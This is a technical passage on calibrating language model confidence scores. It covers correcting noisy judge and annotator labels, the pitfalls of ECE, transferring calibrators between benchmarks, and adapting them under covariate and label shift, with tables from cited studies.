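| Low scores | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| High scores | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.647 | 0.043 |

The strict grader's acceptance rate rises by 0.32 from the low group to the high group, and the lenient grader's rises by 0.24. Each rise equals that grader's b − a times the difference in accuracy, so the strict grader's b − a is 4/3 of the lenient grader's. The graders also both accept an answer more often than chance would predict, because both respond to whether it is right. In a group with accuracy μ, the excess is μ(1 − μ) times the product of their two values of b − a.

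The table has six independent numbers, and there are six unknowns: two error rates for each grader and an accuracy for each group. Two solutions fit the table, one with accuracies of 0.5 and 0.9, and another with accuracies of 0.5 and 0.1 in which both graders do worse than chance. The developer picks between them by assuming that at least one grader accepts right answers more often than wrong ones.

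The method also assumes that each grader has the same error rates in both groups, and that the graders' mistakes are unrelated once the true label is fixed. The groups must differ in accuracy, and if they differ only slightly, the estimates become unstable.

With three or more graders, the developer can ignore the scores and use the model that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed in 1979. Three graders can produce eight patterns of verdicts, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. There are again as many unknowns, since the model has one overall accuracy and two error rates per grader. The usual algorithm starts from a guess at these values and computes the probability that each answer is right, given its verdicts. It then recalculates the accuracy and error rates using those probabilities as weights, and repeats both steps until the values settle. It can settle on a poor solution,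 so running it from several starting points is worthwhile.

The Dawid-Skene model needs at least three graders that do better or worse than chance, and their mistakes must be independent given the true label. Four graders supply 15 numbers for nine unknowns, which leaves enough to check whether the model fits.

A majority vote is simpler but does not remove the bias. If three strict graders make unrelated mistakes, the majority accepts 94% of correct answers and fewer than 1% of wrong ones, so a true accuracy of 0.9 is still measured as 0.85.

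### Tests on tables and photographs

Hanada and Futami tested corrected calibrators on four datasets about people, including ACSIncome, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than a cutoff. They trained six kinds of predictor on the original labels, then simulated two, three or four annotators by flipping labels at rates between 2% and 30%. They fitted the calibrators using only the annotators' labels. The uncorrected versions used the average of those labels. The corrected versions used error rates estimated by a variant of the Dawid-Skene algorithm that also uses the scores, and gave more weight to the more reliable annotators.

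The table gives the ECE on separate test data with the original labels, multiplied by 100, so 6.58 means an ECE of 0.0658.

| Dataset | No calibrator | Temperature, raw | Temperature, corrected | Platt, raw | Platt, corrected | Binning, raw | Binning, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 6.58 | 12.22 | 3.00 | 12.31 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 0.80 |
| CreditDefault | 8.43 | 12.50 | 5.54 | 10.09 | 2.37 | 9.06 | 1.51 |
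| HMDA | 6.44 | 15.33 | 4.44 | 14.01 | 1.96 | 11.39 | 0.79 |
| MEPS | 10.65 | 19.12 | 12.09 | 11.76 | 3.37 | 10.56 | 2.39 |

Fitting to the raw labels made calibration worse in 11 of the 12 cases. Correction improved it in 11. The exception was temperature scaling on MEPS, where the ECE rose from 10.65 to 12.09.

The likely reason is that temperature scaling has no offset. In another experiment with artificial data, the ECE was 0.114 before fitting. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.066 with either corrected or perfect labels, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.010 with corrected labels and 0.006 with perfect ones. Correcting the labels therefore worked nearly as well as having perfect ones, but it could not make up for the unsuitable curve that temperature scaling fits. The theoretical guarantee for corrected temperature and Platt scaling also concerns log loss, which can fall while ECE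 rises.

These simulated annotators satisfied the method's assumptions by design. For a harder test, Hanada and Futami used CIFAR-10N, which contains 50,000 small photographs, each labeled by three people. They reduced the task to telling animals from vehicles, used an image model's probability of "animal" as the score, and kept the dataset's original labels for checking. All figures are again multiplied by 100.

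| Calibrator | ECE, original labels | ECE, annotators' average labels | Corrected ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.13 | 2.83 | 2.44 |
| Binning, raw | 4.35 | 0.45 | 4.70 |
| Binning, corrected | 0.47 | 4.29 | 0.48 |
| Platt, raw | 5.75 | 2.14 | 6.07 |
| Platt, corrected | 0.64 | 4.78 | 0.36 |

Anyone with only the annotators' labels would choose binning on raw labels, which doubles the true error. Feng and colleagues found the same reversal with exact match. The last column, which uses corrected labels for both fitting and testing, shows which calibrators are better without using any of the original labels.

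The result is encouraging because earlier research had shown that the annotators' mistakes depend on the image, whereas the method assumes constant error rates. But few photographs of animals look like vehicles, so many of the mistakes may have been due to carelessness, which suits the method. None of these data are language model answers, and there are good reasons to expect the assumptions to fail more seriously for those.

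### Error rates that change from model to model

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* measures how much a judge's error rates can differ between two models it grades. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Mistral Large, the judge, then read their reasoning without the final answer or an answer key and decided whether it led to the correct option. The table shows the results for biology.

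| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 points |
| Correct answers accepted (b) | 74.6% | 98.8% | |
| Wrong answers accepted (a) | 65.2% | 60.5% | |
| Accuracy according to the judge | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 points |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 points |
| Corrected with each model's own rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 points |

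(The estimates are medians over resampled data, so the differences are not exact subtractions.)

The judge favored the weaker model, and correcting both models with Qwen's error rates more than doubled the mistake. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −49 to −19 points, so the result looked conclusive. Using each model's own error rates gave an interval from −64 to +53 points. It was too wide to be useful because b − a was only 0.09 for Gemma 3.

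Biology was the worst of the four subjects. In mathematics, b − a was 0.40 for Gemma 3 and 0.52 for Qwen 2.5, and the interval for the gap between them included zero. But sharing the error rates between the models turned a true difference of 0.3 points into an estimate of −8.9, with an interval that excluded zero. A small audit can therefore miss a difference in error rates that is large enough to distort the estimate. Judges with a reference answer should do better than this one, but a developer would still be wise to audit each model separately and repeat the audit when the model changes.

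A calibrator faces a similar problem within a single model when the grader's error rates vary with the confidence score, which answer length can cause. In the earlier example, 75% of both short and long answers are right, but the grader accepts 95% of the correct short ones and only 60% of the correct long ones. Averaged over both lengths, b is 0.775. Correcting with this average raises the observed accuracy from 0.71 to 0.92 for short answers and from 0.45 to 0.58 for long ones. The overall accuracy is now right, but the false difference between short and long answers has grown from 0.26 to 0.34. Estimating b separately for each length would bring both accuracies to 0.75, but would require a larger audit.

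### Mistakes that judges share

The methods that need no human labels have a further weakness, because language model judges often make the same mistakes. Suppose three judges use the same references, which omit 20% of the correct answers. Each judge accepts 95% of the correct answers that the references cover but only 5% of those they omit, the same rate as for wrong answers.

The Dawid-Skene model fits these verdicts perfectly, with a = 0.05 and b = 0.95. But its two classes are "covered by the references" and "everything else", so it estimates a true accuracy of 0.9 as 0.72. Adding a fourth or tenth judge with the same references would not help, and the spare numbers would not reveal the problem. A human audit would reveal it if the auditors looked up the facts instead of relying on the references.

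Human labels also make it possible to use judges from the same family. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) combined many judges' votes on which of two responses is better, then used labeled comparisons to calibrate the combined probability. On JudgeBench, a panel of 38 judges from nine families had a lower log loss than a panel with one judge per family (0.0157 against 0.0185), so the additional judges from each family still added some information. On RewardBench, the full panel of 104 judges reached a log loss of 0.01 with 75 labels, while the five most accurate judges needed more than 300.

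These log losses are surprisingly low. Each comparison predicted on the wrong side of 0.5 adds at least 0.69 to the total loss, so with an average loss of 0.01, at most 1.4% of comparisons can be wrong. Before calibration, the full RewardBench panel was wrong on 6.4%, and a three-parameter curve would not normally correct most of those errors. The finding that weak judges are worth keeping is plausible, but the exact reduction in labels needs confirmation.

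### Judge scores instead of verdicts

Many judges can return a number, such as a rating from 0 to 100, and reducing it to "accept" or "reject" loses information. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) instead uses isotonic regression on a small labeled sample to convert judge scores into expected labels, then averages the converted scores over all the answers. On 9,999 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, the typical error of the estimated win rate was 0.004, against 0.061 for the correction based on verdicts, and the confidence intervals were nine times narrower. In a separate test, where GPT-5 supplied the reference labels instead of people, adding answer length to the regression raised the share of model pairs ranked in the right order from 91.8% to 94.4%.

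The advantage depends on the labeled sample having the same proportion of positive labels as the test data. When Landesberg and Narayan changed that proportion in the labeled sample only, from about 0.5 to 0.3 or 0.7, their method was off by 0.14, while the correction based on verdicts stayed within 0.007 of the truth on average.

This is a serious limitation for a calibrator, because the proportion of right answers should change with the confidence score. With the strict grader and the perfectly calibrated model that has equal numbers of answers at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, an accepted answer has a 94% chance of being right across all the answers, and a rejected one 14%. Using these probabilities as labels gives accuracies of 0.76, 0.50 and 0.24 at the three scores. These estimates are pulled toward the overall average and are on the whole worse than those from the uncorrected verdicts, which are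 0.77, 0.45 and 0.13. The corrected label U gives 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1.

The remedy is to include the model's confidence score in the regression along with the judge's verdicts. Hanada and Futami show that the probability that an answer is right, given both the verdicts and the score, averages to the true accuracy at every score. Estimating this probability requires human labels across the whole range of scores, so the judge replaces fewer of them.

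Landesberg and Narayan also propose a check that works with any correction. For each new model, the developer obtains 50 to 200 reference labels and tests whether they differ on average from the corrected values. Three of the four models they tested passed. The fourth, instructed to give unhelpful answers, failed because the judge's converted scores were 0.31 too high. A calibrator should be tested the same way within ranges of confidence and, if length is a concern, within short and long answers, since errors in opposite directions can cancel in the overall average.

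### Mistakes in the human labels

All of this assumes the human labels are correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* states this assumption and leaves disagreement between people to future work. Small human errors can matter a lot when the model is usually right. Suppose 90% of the answers are correct, and the auditors approve 97% of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones. Then 22% of the answers they reject are correct. The strict grader accepts most of those, so its false-positive rate appears to be 0.23 instead of 0.05. The corrected accuracy is then 0.88 where the true accuracy is 0.9, but only 0.36 where the true accuracy is 0.5.

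Rechecking the answers that the auditors reject would catch most of these mistakes, since that group is small and contains many of them. A sample of the approved answers also needs rechecking, or the wrong approvals will remain. Another option is to treat the auditors as additional graders and estimate their error rates with the Dawid-Skene model, which requires several people to mark each answer.

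Neither approach helps when a question is vague and reasonable people disagree about the answer. Correcting the label assumes that every answer is either right or wrong and that disagreement means somebody made a mistake. For open-ended questions, the developer may first have to decide what counts as correct.

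## Fitting and testing on the same kind of data

A calibrator can reach a near-perfect ECE without using the confidence scores. Llama-3.1-8B answers 82.4% of GSM8K questions correctly. Suppose a calibrator fitted to a set of answers with that accuracy gives every answer a confidence of 0.824. On new GSM8K questions, its ECE is zero apart from sampling noise, but its AUROC is no better than chance, as with the constant score in the ten-answer example. On GSMHard, where the same model is right 35.0% of the time, a confidence of 0.824 is 47 points too high.

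A low ECE on held-out questions from the same benchmark is therefore evidence that the calibrator did more than fit noise, and that confidence will match accuracy, on average, for more questions of that kind marked by the same grader. It is no evidence about other kinds of questions, and very little evidence about whether the scores are useful.

Some real calibrators come close to giving every answer the same confidence score. The temperature-scaling methods that Ni and colleagues tested mostly used temperatures between 5 and 10. These temperatures lowered ECE by moving all the scores toward the model's average accuracy, but AUROC remained poor.

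The Brier score better shows what a calibrator adds. On GSM8K, the constant scores 0.824 × 0.176 = 0.145. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, Llama's raw answer-token probabilities scored 0.167, and isotonic regression lowered this to 0.134. The constant would have achieved two-thirds of that improvement.

### Errors that cancel in the average

Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of mathematics and history questions. Among answers with a score of 0.7, 50% of the mathematics answers and 90% of the history answers are right. The average is 70%, so the score looks perfectly calibrated, and a held-out test on the same mixture will give the same result. But the score is off by 20 points for anyone who asks about only one subject. If four in five questions are about mathematics, accuracy at 0.7 falls to 58%.

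In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) found the same thing within a single topic. They calibrated Qwen3-8B's P(True) scores separately by topic, then looked at 87 held-out answers about computer security with calibrated scores between 0.7 and 0.8. Mean confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%. In 34 of the answers, the model had seriously considered more than one option in its written reasoning, and 50.0% of these were right, compared with 90.6% of the other 53. The groups are small and this is a selected example, but the 41-point difference is over four times its standard error.

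A single temperature is especially prone to this. Khan and Misri fitted a temperature of 2.43 to all the Laya questions, but one bucket needed 0.75 and another 4.20. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested several versions of Laya in Portuguese and English. One had an ECE of 0.045 over all the Portuguese questions but 0.312 on those about dates and times. Part of the difference arises because ECE is biased upward in small groups. Still, 0.312 is well above 0.195, which the ECE of perfectly calibrated scores rarely exceeded in Khan and Misri's simulated groups of 25.

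Averaging also hides errors at rare scores. After isotonic regression, Qwen3-4B had an ECE of 0.019 on GSM8K, yet confidence in one of the ten bins was off by 0.80. That bin can hold at most 2.4% of the answers, because a larger share would push the ECE above 0.019.

### From one mathematics benchmark to another

Ma and colleagues also fitted calibrators to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B on GSM8K and GSMHard, then applied each one unchanged to the other dataset or the other model. The table gives the ECE on the target. For comparison, the last column gives the ECE from always predicting the source model's test accuracy on the source dataset.

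| Fitted on | Used on | No calibrator | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.413 | 0.539 | 0.474 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.474 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.264 | 0.244 | 0.237 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.304 | 0.051 | 0.237 |
| Llama, GSM8K | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.114 |
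| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.624 | 0.824 | 0.114 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.113 | 0.295 | 0.351 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.095 | 0.304 | 0.351 |

Calibrators fitted on GSM8K helped on GSMHard in all four cases. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems, because Llama is so overconfident on GSMHard that almost any reduction in confidence helps, and the constant did better than the transferred temperature. Isotonic regression fitted on GSMHard itself reached 0.064.

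Transferring calibrators in the reverse direction, from GSMHard to GSM8K, made calibration worse in three of four cases. For Llama, isotonic regression raised the ECE by 0.189 and temperature scaling by 0.213. The best temperature was 2.37 on GSMHard and 1.82 on GSM8K, so the transferred temperature lowered confidence too far. The exception was temperature scaling for Qwen, which slightly improved calibration.

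Moving a calibrator between models could be worse still. The temperature fitted to Qwen on GSM8K was 3.90, and applying it to Llama gave an ECE of 0.824, equal to Llama's accuracy. This would happen if nearly every calibrated score were close to zero, which is possible because this temperature applies to the logits of the whole vocabulary. Applying Qwen's isotonic map to Llama gave an ECE of 0.624 and a Brier score of 0.534, the same values that a constant output of 0.2 would give. Qwen's raw scores on GSM8K average almost exactly 1, so Llama's slightly lower scores probably all fell on one of the map's low steps.

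In the last row, the same kind of overcorrection counts as a success. Qwen's temperature appears to have lowered Llama's average confidence on GSMHard from about 0.97 to about 0.05. Since accuracy was 35%, average confidence would be about 0.30 too low instead of about 0.62 too high. Ma and colleagues conclude that calibration data should match the target model and difficulty wherever possible.

Cutoffs can also fail when they are fitted on one benchmark and used on another. *SCOPE* (2026) sets cutoffs for language model judges so that at most 10% of the accepted judgments are wrong. Cutoffs from an easier benchmark allowed error rates of up to 20% on harder ones, while those from harder benchmarks were too strict, with error rates of 3.5% to 6.7%.

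### Twelve transfers between question sets

Fedorova and colleagues transferred calibrators between four benchmarks, using Qwen3-8B's P(True) scores throughout. MMLU and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice, while TriviaQA and PopQA ask for short factual answers. The table gives Brier scores for histogram binning, and one row shows the score for a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy on the target benchmark.

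| Fitted on | MMLU (83.3% right) | MMLU-Pro (75.4%) | TriviaQA (62.0%) | PopQA (21.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibrator | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| MMLU | 0.137 | 0.187 | 0.259 | 0.464 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.142 | 0.184 | 0.247 | 0.437 |
| TriviaQA | 0.195 | 0.255 | 0.209 | 0.242 |
| PopQA | 0.439 | 0.461 | 0.319 | 0.148 |
| Constant | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.166 |

Fitting on the target benchmark was always best. Five of the twelve transfers were worse than using no calibrator, and all five involved PopQA, whose accuracy is by far the lowest. Calibrators transferred between MMLU and MMLU-Pro did almost as well as in-domain ones. But even the in-domain calibrators barely beat the constant baseline on those two benchmarks, so the transferred calibrators were mostly carrying over the overall accuracy, which is about four in five on both.

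Fedorova and colleagues also corrected the scores using ten yes-or-no properties of the model's reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty. These calibrators beat histogram binning in all twelve transfers and did worse than the raw scores only in the transfer from PopQA to MMLU (0.240 against 0.233). The researchers suggest that the properties mean the same thing across benchmarks.

A transferred calibrator can occasionally beat one fitted on the target. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) calibrated the wording of answers. They corrected a confidence score with Platt scaling, had a language model add hedges such as "probably" to match it, and had three other models rate how confident the new text sounded. They calculated ECE by comparing those ratings with correctness. A Platt scaling map for token probabilities fitted on SQuAD 2.0, a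 reading comprehension benchmark, reduced the ECE on TruthfulQA from 0.369 to 0.143. The map fitted on TruthfulQA reduced it only to 0.213.

According to Yeh and colleagues, a calibrator can learn little from a benchmark with slight miscalibration. A benchmark with larger and more consistent overconfidence produces a stronger correction, which transfers if the errors go in the same direction. This only loosely fits the example, because the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.229 on TruthfulQA and 0.278 on SQuAD. The rewriting may matter more. Before rewriting, Platt-scaled token probabilities had an average ECE of 0.085 across models and benchmarks, so much of the remaining 0.213 probably came from text that still sounded too confident. A stronger correction could have offset that. Maps fitted on MMLU, where the models were most accurate, never beat the in-domain map on either other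 benchmark.

### Tuning on the test set

All these comparisons tested calibrators on different answers from the ones used to fit them. On the answers used for fitting, histogram binning and isotonic regression always have an ECE of exactly zero, even if the labels are random, because each calibrated score is the accuracy of the answers that receive it.

In the Laya study, Khan and Misri compared ECE on new answers with ECE on the answers used for the fit. Average ECE was higher on new answers by 0.108 for isotonic regression, 0.059 for histogram binning and 0.043 for Platt scaling, while the difference for temperature scaling was practically zero. These figures depend on the split. Platt scaling's ECE on new answers was 0.078 with the original split, but 0.046 when the procedure was repeated with ten other splits.

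Choosing a calibrator, a prompt or a number of bins by its test ECE is a milder form of the same mistake, and small test sets make it worse. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) drew random subsets of 771 questions from WinoBias, a test of gender bias, and measured the ECE of DeepSeek-8B on each.

| Answers in the subset | Mean ECE | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.263 | 0.038 |
| 100 | 0.252 | 0.026 |
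| 250 | 0.242 | 0.015 |
| 500 | 0.240 | 0.008 |

The last standard deviation is too low because subsets of 500 drawn from 771 questions overlap heavily. Correcting for this gives about 0.013. If a researcher tested five equally good variants with 100 answers and the errors in their measured ECEs were independent, the lowest ECE would be about 0.03 below the average. Testing the variants on the same answers makes these errors partly correlated, which reduces this gap but doesn't remove it.

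ECE also depends on the number of bins. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU changed by up to about 13% of its value between 10 and 20 bins, because most of the stated confidences were 90, 95 or 100.

### When only one method is fitted to the benchmark

A method adjusted with labels from a benchmark has an advantage over one that is not. Ma and colleagues compared P(True) with a dropout-based score, which measures how much the answer's token probabilities vary when random parts of the model are switched off in repeated runs. They used 100 labeled examples from the calibration split to choose the dropout rate for each model and dataset. This is sound practice, but P(True) had no comparable adjustment.

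On GSMHard, the dropout score had a lower ECE than P(True) for all five models. After isotonic regression on both scores, P(True) had the lower ECE for three of the five. For Llama-3.1-8B, the regression reduced the ECE of the dropout score from 0.152 to 0.122 and that of P(True) from 0.333 to 0.057. The intervals still overlap, so the fitted scores are best considered comparable.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) alters the parts of a model that inflate its stated confidence. On PopQA, this reduced the ECE of Llama-3.2-3B from 0.568 to 0.018. The paper also fitted the standard calibrators on half of the answers, and Platt scaling reached 0.008 on the other half. Platt scaling had a lower ECE than either version of the new method in all four combinations of model and dataset. This doesn't show that Platt scaling is more useful, because the comparison gives only ECE, and assigning every answer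 the same well-chosen confidence would also produce a low ECE.

A fair comparison gives every method the same labels and a similar amount of tuning. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) tried three settings of a competing training method for each model, about as many as for its own method, and tested both on a different dataset from the one used for training. Comparisons between models should also control for accuracy, because *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) found that doing so can change which model looks better calibrated.

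### What to report

A report of recalibrated confidence should begin with where the calibration questions came from, how many answers there were, and how the researchers selected them. Even the training and test questions of one benchmark can differ. After isotonic regression on 7,473 calibration answers, Llama-3.1-8B still had an ECE of 0.056 on GSM8K, more than sampling noise would explain with that many answers. One possible reason is that the calibration set consisted of GSM8K's public training questions, which the model may have seen during its own training.

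The report should also name the grader. Ma and colleagues used a program that looked for the final answer after a particular marker. DeepSeek-R1-8B had learned a different format, and they suspect this is the main reason for its low accuracy. Some of its GSM8K answers that were marked wrong may therefore have been right. Its ECE after isotonic regression was still 0.012, the lowest of the five models, so a reader could not detect such labeling errors from the ECE alone.

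ECE needs a proper score beside it, along with the score of a constant. Grouping answers by confidence splits the Brier score into three parts:

Brier = Σ w(c − a)² − Σ w(a − ā)² + ā(1 − ā)

Here w is the share of answers with score c, a is their accuracy, and ā is the overall accuracy. The first part measures miscalibration, and the second, resolution, measures how much accuracy varies with the score. The third is the Brier score of a constant score, which has zero resolution. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three confidence scores with ECEs of 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043, which are too close to tell apart. But the score based on agreement among repeated answers had more than double the resolution of the model's stated confidence.

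AUROC is also useful, but it can be high for a score that reflects only the difficulty of the question. In a simulation, *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) scored all ten answers to each question with the fraction of them that were right. The score had a perfect ECE and an AUROC of 0.83, although it could not distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

Finally, the report should include a result on other data, with calibration and ranking shown separately, as in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), an audit of 1,176 transfers. The two can fail for different reasons. In *Shared Doubt* (2026), a confidence predictor trained on French questions ranked answers less well in languages more distant from French, while its calibration seemed to depend more on the model's accuracy in each language.

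For isotonic regression on Llama-3.1-8B's answer-token probabilities, such a report could be short:

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Calibration set | 7,473 GSM8K training questions |
| Grader | Program that extracts the final number and compares it with the key |
| Test set | 1,319 GSM8K test questions |
| ECE, ten bins | 0.056 (95% interval 0.038 to 0.076), from 0.166 |
| Brier score | 0.134, from 0.167; constant at test accuracy 0.145 |
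| ECE on GSMHard, same calibrator | 0.413, from 0.622 |

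## Moving a calibrator to a new domain with unlabeled inputs

A developer who moves a calibrator to a new domain usually has the users' questions, the model's answers and their confidence scores from that domain, but not the correctness labels. The developer cannot determine from these data how to adjust the calibrator without making a further assumption.

In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Fariya Afrin and Ibne Farabi Shihab prove this with two imaginary target domains. Every answer in both domains has the same input and the same score, but a quarter of the answers are right in the first domain and three quarters in the second. Any method that uses only labeled source data and unlabeled target data receives the same data in both cases, so it returns the same confidence, q. Its calibration error is |q − 1/4| in the first domain and |q − 3/4| in the second. These errors add up to at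 least 1/2, so one must be at least 1/4. The best choice, q = 1/2, is off by 1/4 in both domains.

Neither more unlabeled data nor a better algorithm would help. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that one can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target domain only if the assumptions and the available data together determine the probability of each label given the input. Every method for this problem therefore depends on an assumption about how the two domains differ.

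### Covariate shift

One common assumption, covariate shift, is that the mix of inputs changes but the chance of a right answer to any given input does not. If x stands for the complete input and the subscripts s and t for source and target,

P_s(y | x) = P_t(y | x), while P_s(x) ≠ P_t(x)

The accuracy at each score can still change. In the earlier example, 50% of the mathematics answers and 90% of the history answers with a score of 0.7 are right. When the share of mathematics questions rises from half to four fifths, accuracy at that score falls from 70% to 58%.

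The standard remedy is importance weighting, which gives more weight to source answers whose inputs are more common in the target. Let L(x, y) be a calibrator's loss on one answer, such as its log loss, and let w(x) = P_t(x) / P_s(x). Then

expected target loss = Σ_x P_t(x) Σ_y P(y | x) L(x, y)

= Σ_x P_s(x) w(x) Σ_y P(y | x) L(x, y)

= expected source loss, with each answer weighted by w(x)

In the first line, P(y | x) has no subscript because we assume it is the same in both domains. The second line replaces P_t(x) with w(x)P_s(x). Minimizing the weighted loss on labeled source answers therefore fits the calibrator to the target. In the example, the weights are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for mathematics and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for history, and the weighted accuracy at confidence 0.7 is (1.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9)/2 = 0.58.

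Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, derived the identity for calibration losses and tested it on artificial data. When they fitted isotonic regression to the source data without weights, nearly all the target points with a calibrated score between 0.7 and 0.8 were positive. With the true weights, which they knew because they had generated the data, the fit was close to one that used target labels.

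Sometimes no weights are necessary. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) shows that under covariate shift, accuracy at a given score stays the same exactly when answers with that score have the same average chance of being right in both domains. If 70% of answers with a score of 0.7 were right in both mathematics and history, that score would stay calibrated for any mixture of the two subjects.

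### Estimating the weights

Nobody can write down the probability of a whole question and answer, but the weights require only a ratio. Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, estimate it by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. With equal numbers of each, if the classifier gives a probability d(x) that an input came from the target, the weight is

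w(x) = d(x) / (1 − d(x))

If 50 of 100 source questions and 80 of 100 target questions are about mathematics, a mathematics question has an 80/130 chance of coming from the target. The odds are 80 to 50, which again gives a weight of 1.6. If the samples differ in size, the developer also multiplies the odds by the number of source inputs and divides by the number of target inputs.

Every kind of input in the target must also occur in the source. If the target includes law questions and the source has none, there are no law labels to weight. Partial overlap is enough in principle, but it makes the fit noisier. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², roughly measures the loss. With 100 source labels divided equally between the two subjects, this is 74. If only five of the 100 were about mathematics, each would have a weight of 16, and the effective sample size would fall below 8.

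Developers often cap the largest weights, which reduces noise but biases the fit toward the source domain. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) instead averages fits that use different degrees of weighting.

### Label shift

Label shift makes the reverse assumption, that P(x | y) stays the same and P(y) changes. When y is correctness, right answers in the target domain resemble right answers in the source domain, and likewise for wrong answers, but the model's accuracy, π, differs between the two.

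By Bayes' rule, the correction multiplies the odds of every calibrated score by the same factor:

target odds = source odds × [π_t / (1 − π_t)] ÷ [π_s / (1 − π_s)]

This is equivalent to changing the offset in Platt scaling. The target accuracy π_t is unknown, but *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) describes a way to estimate it that Marco Saerens and colleagues published in 2002. The method, a case of expectation-maximization (EM), starts with π_t = π_s, corrects the target scores with the formula, and averages the corrected scores to get a new π_t. It repeats the correction and averaging until π_t settles.

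For example, suppose 75% of the answers in the source have a calibrated score of 0.9 and the rest have 0.5, so the accuracy is 80%. In the target, only 61% have the higher score, so the first estimate of π_t is the average score, 0.74. Correcting the scores for this lower accuracy gives 0.87 and 0.42, with an average of 0.69. Repeating the correction with this new estimate gives an average of 0.65, and the estimate eventually settles at 0.50, with scores of 0.69 and 0.20.

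Under covariate shift, with the score as the only input, the scores of 0.9 and 0.5 are still correct, and the same target data give an accuracy of 74%. The estimated accuracy is therefore 74% or 50%, depending entirely on the developer's assumption. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with two overlapping bell curves and show that, for any classifier, a method that gives the right error rate under one assumption gives the wrong one under the other.

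The developer can also use the estimate of π_t to weight the source labels when refitting a calibrator. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) defines the weight as a label's share in the target domain divided by its share in the source domain. In the example, right answers would get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and wrong ones 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.

The EM procedure treats the source scores as true probabilities, so errors in them carry over into π_t. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* reports that temperature scaling leaves a systematic bias, with the average predicted probability of each class differing from its true share even on source data. Adding a bias term for each class corrects this. For a single score, the offset in Platt scaling makes the same correction.

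According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), earlier work established EM as the best method for estimating label shift after training. But that work created the shift by resampling a test set to change its class proportions, which guaranteed that the label shift assumption held. The source data must also contain every label that occurs in the target data. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) describes a related failure in models that first narrow a list of options. If that step drops the correct option, its probability becomes zero, and correcting the base rate cannot restore it.

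### Methods from image classification

Much of the early work on this problem used image classifiers, where shifts between collections of pictures are easy to set up. Park and colleagues fitted temperatures on one collection and measured ECE on another. Their collections included MNIST and USPS, which contain handwritten digits, and SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers. They also included Amazon and DSLR, which contain pictures of office objects from the online store and from a camera, respectively.

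| Source and target | No calibrator | Temperature, no weights | Temperature, weighted | Weighted, with aligned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS to MNIST | 0.424 | 0.369 | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| MNIST to USPS | 0.213 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.109 |
| MNIST to SVHN | 0.600 | 0.103 | 0.255 | 0.086 |
| DSLR to Amazon | 0.351 | 0.662 | 0.659 | 0.213 |

Weights alone improved calibration substantially in the first row, made it worse than unweighted temperature scaling in the next two, and had little effect in the last row. For the last column, the researchers trained an extra part of the network to produce features from which a classifier cannot tell source from target. This makes the domains overlap, but it doesn't guarantee that the same features imply the same chance of a correct prediction in both. From MNIST to SVHN, the ECE in the last column also varied between runs, with a standard deviation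 of 0.056 over ten, probably because only a few source images had weights far from zero.

Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, chose a temperature for the target without using weights. They corrupted labeled source images at several levels of severity and fitted a temperature at each level. They then used the temperature from the level whose average confidence was closest to the target's. This assumes that two sets of images with the same average confidence need the same temperature.

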